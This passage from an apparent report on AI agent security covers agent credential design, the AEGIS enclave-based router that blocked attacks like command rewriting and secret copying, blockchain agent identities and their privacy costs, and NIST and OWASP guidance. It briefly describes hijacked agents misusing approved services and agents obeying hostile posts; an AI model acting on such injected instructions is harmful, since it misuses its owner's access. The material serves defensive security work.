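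Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* combines many of these measures. Each agent would have a separate hardware-protected key for every service, and a person would use a passkey to sign a statement of what the agent may do and for how long. Each risky action would need a new approval. Ganesan hasn't built a full version and acknowledges that a hijacked agent could still misuse the services its owner had approved.

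### Sealed routers

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes AEGIS, a design that would greatly reduce the need to trust a router's operator. The part of the router that handles readable text runs in an enclave, an area of the processor that the operator can't read or alter. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the code inside. A small program on the customer's machine compares this fingerprint with that of the audited code and sends the request only if they match. The operator still chooses which account to use and sees the token count for billing.

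All four attacks the researchers tried, including rewriting commands and copying secrets, succeeded against an ordinary router but failed against AEGIS. For a small request, the sealed router added about 6 milliseconds to a model call that takes around a second.

Customers still have to trust the hardware maker and whoever audited the code. The code that handles their text is only 851 lines, so auditing it is realistic. In a small trial, one AI coding agent found 8 of the 10 flaws that the researchers had planted, and another found all 10. The operator can also see the size and timing of each encrypted piece of a response, which other researchers have used to reconstruct some of the text.

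AEGIS also assumes that the model's provider is honest and secure. It would have stopped the nine routers that inserted malicious code in Liu and colleagues' test, but not the thefts Moore found, which took place at companies running the models. A reseller could also run a sealed router on stolen accounts, because the operator supplies the provider's key. A reseller who makes money by reading prompts has no reason to install AEGIS, so customers would have to insist on it.

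### Verifiable identities and privacy

RNWY's *1.36 Million Agents, Zero Reputation* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should depend on its history instead of a key that anyone can copy. RNWY sells such a system, which gives each agent a blockchain token that the owner can't transfer and shows other users how old the agent is and who has vouched for it. A thief with the agent's Moltbook key wouldn't gain that history.

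This helps only if platforms check it. If Moltbook accepted the API key alone, a thief could still post under the agent's name. If it also required a signature from the agent's blockchain wallet, the thief would need the wallet's private key, which an infostealer might have taken from the same machine. An owner could also sell that private key, even though the token itself can't be transferred. RNWY suggests that a victim could destroy the token and register again, but the victim would presumably lose the reputation that the system was supposed to protect.

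A verified identity also can't show whether an agent is following instructions from its owner or from a hostile post. Verification would be most useful for making mass registration more expensive and for finding the person responsible after something goes wrong.

The second benefit also raises the main privacy objection. RNWY approvingly describes AICitizen, a social network that links each agent to a named human steward and keeps a lasting history. The history of an agent that shops, books appointments and writes to people could reveal its owner's health, finances and daily routine. If that history is recorded on a public blockchain, nobody can delete it. Someone who wants to discuss an illness or criticise an employer through an agent would have good reason to avoid the system.

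Ganesan's design exposes less to the public because each service gets a different key. But it ties every credential to a named person and records each action the agent takes with it, so anyone who can read those records could reconstruct much of that person's working day. A platform could also check an owner's identity privately and publish only that it had done so. The platform's database would then hold the link between agent and owner, and Moltbook has already exposed such a table.

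### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working on these questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asked how organisations should identify agents, how they should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether an identity should be permanent or last for a single task. A single-task identity leaves less of a trail, but it can't build up a reputation.

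NIST (2026) also asked about controls against prompt injection and accepted comments until 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". NIST has published a summary of the responses there and plans to release more material when it is ready. The project to demonstrate working solutions was still being planned when Identiverse described it.

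Kenney and colleagues summarise the 2025 guidance for language models from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. In their summary, OWASP advises developers to keep tokens away from the model, run tools with the individual user's permissions and grant only the access a task needs. In its separate list for MCP, under entry MCP01 on poorly managed tokens and exposed secrets, OWASP warns against long-lived tokens, keys written into code, and secrets left in a model's memory or in logs.
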